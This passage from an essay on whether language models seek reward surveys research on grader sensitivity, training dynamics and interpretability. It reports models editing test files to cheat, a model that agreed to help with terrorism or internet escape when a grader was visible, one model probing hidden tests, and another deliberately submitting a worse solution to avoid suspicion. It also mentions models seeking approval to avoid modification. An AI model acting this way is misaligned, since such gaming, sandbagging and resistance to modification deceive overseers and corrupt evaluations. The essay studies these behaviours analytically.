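The method also picked out models that should be sensitive to graders. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. For one of these, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

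This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader came to influence o3's behaviour more. It comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. But it is hard to see why such side effects would grow much more for the grader than for anyone else during the run.

### Is approval an end, a means or a trigger?

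Højmark and colleagues call a model "reward-seeking" if its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They say this covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that values it as a means, for example to stop its developers from modifying it. The chain of evaluations ends at approval only in the first kind of model.

The same technique could help tell them apart. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that its grades change its parameters, and another copy on documents saying that its grades go into a file nobody uses. The second copy would have no reason to please the grader if it sought approval only to avoid modification, but it would try as hard as the first if it sought approval for its own sake.

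A visible grader might also trigger a goal, as a low battery does for the robot with the 30 percent rule. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked a late-stage model for a random odd number. A stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The model may value approval, or it may have learned from thousands of coding tasks to find out what is being checked and satisfy it, without valuing anything about the result.

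Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 that seems to favour the routine. Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily but refused to help with terrorism or to escape onto the internet, just as an ordinary model would. It agreed to do these things only when the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible.

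An agent that valued approval above everything else would have a reason to look for graders when it couldn't see one, but Hacker Opus seems to have gone back to its ordinary values instead. This isn't conclusive, because a model that valued approval that much might also behave normally if it thought none was available.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself. For example, a model might want its own way of behaving to survive training, and care about reward only because reward affects whether it does. Such a model would still do what the grader rewards in most experiments, but its chain of evaluations would end at the survival of its behavior rather than at reward.

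### When varied training favours reward-seeking

Reward-seeking can spread without anyone rewarding it directly. Suppose a model thinks about what the grader checks in 20 percent of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the rest. The average success rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44. If training multiplies each kind of attempt's share by its success rate relative to the average, the share that involves thinking about the grader rises to (0.2 × 0.6) / 0.44, or about 27 percent.

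Biologists describe such changes with the Price equation, which in its simplest form is:

change in a trait's frequency = covariance of the trait with success / average success

Here the covariance is 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.032, and dividing by 0.44 gives the same rise of about 7 points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* applies this equation to language model training. In a simple simulation, the reward depended only on an action's quality, and a separate trait was correlated with quality. The trait still became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. So the spread of thoughts about the grader doesn't prove that those thoughts earned the reward.

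Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more detailed framework for measuring why traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including seeking reward. Suppose developers can run 1,000 practice attempts. If they use them all on one task, a trick specific to that task can be practised up to 1,000 times. If they spread them evenly over 100 tasks, each such trick can be practised at most 10 times, but working out what the grader rewards can still be practised in all 1,000 attempts.

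In an earlier mathematical model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking becomes dominant on a single task if it starts out more successful than the alternatives or improves fast enough to overtake them. With many tasks, it can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, as long as it is more successful on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as other skills do. The model is deliberately crude and assumes, for example, that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help an AI that is thinking about the grader.

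The prediction is plausible, but it applies to any strategy that works across many tasks. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also generalises well, yet has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied tasks would give "work out what the user wants" as much practice as "work out what the grader rewards", and both would earn the same reward whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Varied training should favour the second strategy mainly where the grader rewards something the user doesn't want, as in badly designed tasks that reward cheating.

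### What could a language model sense?

The delivery robot has a gauge, so we can ask whether it values the reading. A language model receives text, and the training program normally calculates the reward after the model has finished its answer, without showing it the number. If the model's evaluations ended at reward, they would end at something it has never sensed.

A model that thinks about reward could have several different things in mind. *Physics of RL* mentions what the grader wants, what will change the model's parameters, and the number in a particular place in the computer's memory. Only the number is much like a gauge reading, and the model would need access to that part of the memory to read it.

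When a model writes and tests programs, it gets something like a reading, because the computer returns a line of text such as "all tests passed". A model that valued this text for itself would be satisfied with a faked result. But Turner argues that when models cheat, they nearly always find an unintended way to do the task, such as writing the expected answers into the program, which is different from pursuing the reward for its own sake. Cheating on tests could come from a desire to see the text, a desire for the grader's approval, or just the goal of making the tests pass.

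Some cases that Højmark and colleagues collect from other evaluations suggest that a model can care about more than the text it sees. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to find out about tests it couldn't see. Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. A model that cared only about the result on its screen would have had no reason to do either.

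Researchers can also look inside the network. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic sampled training episodes from Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs in about 5 percent of them that the model was aware of graders without saying so. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model was using that representation. But representing a grader internally doesn't make the grader's approval an internal state, just as Hibbard's beliefs about his dogs don't make their happiness a fact about him.

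After deployment there is usually no reward, and often no grader. Højmark and colleagues note that the approval a reward-seeking model used to pursue is then undefined. *Physics of RL* suggests that the model might ask itself what a hypothetical good grader would reward, and in that case it could behave perfectly well. But no sensor could register the verdict of a grader that doesn't exist, so the model would have to infer it from what it knows about people and their tasks.
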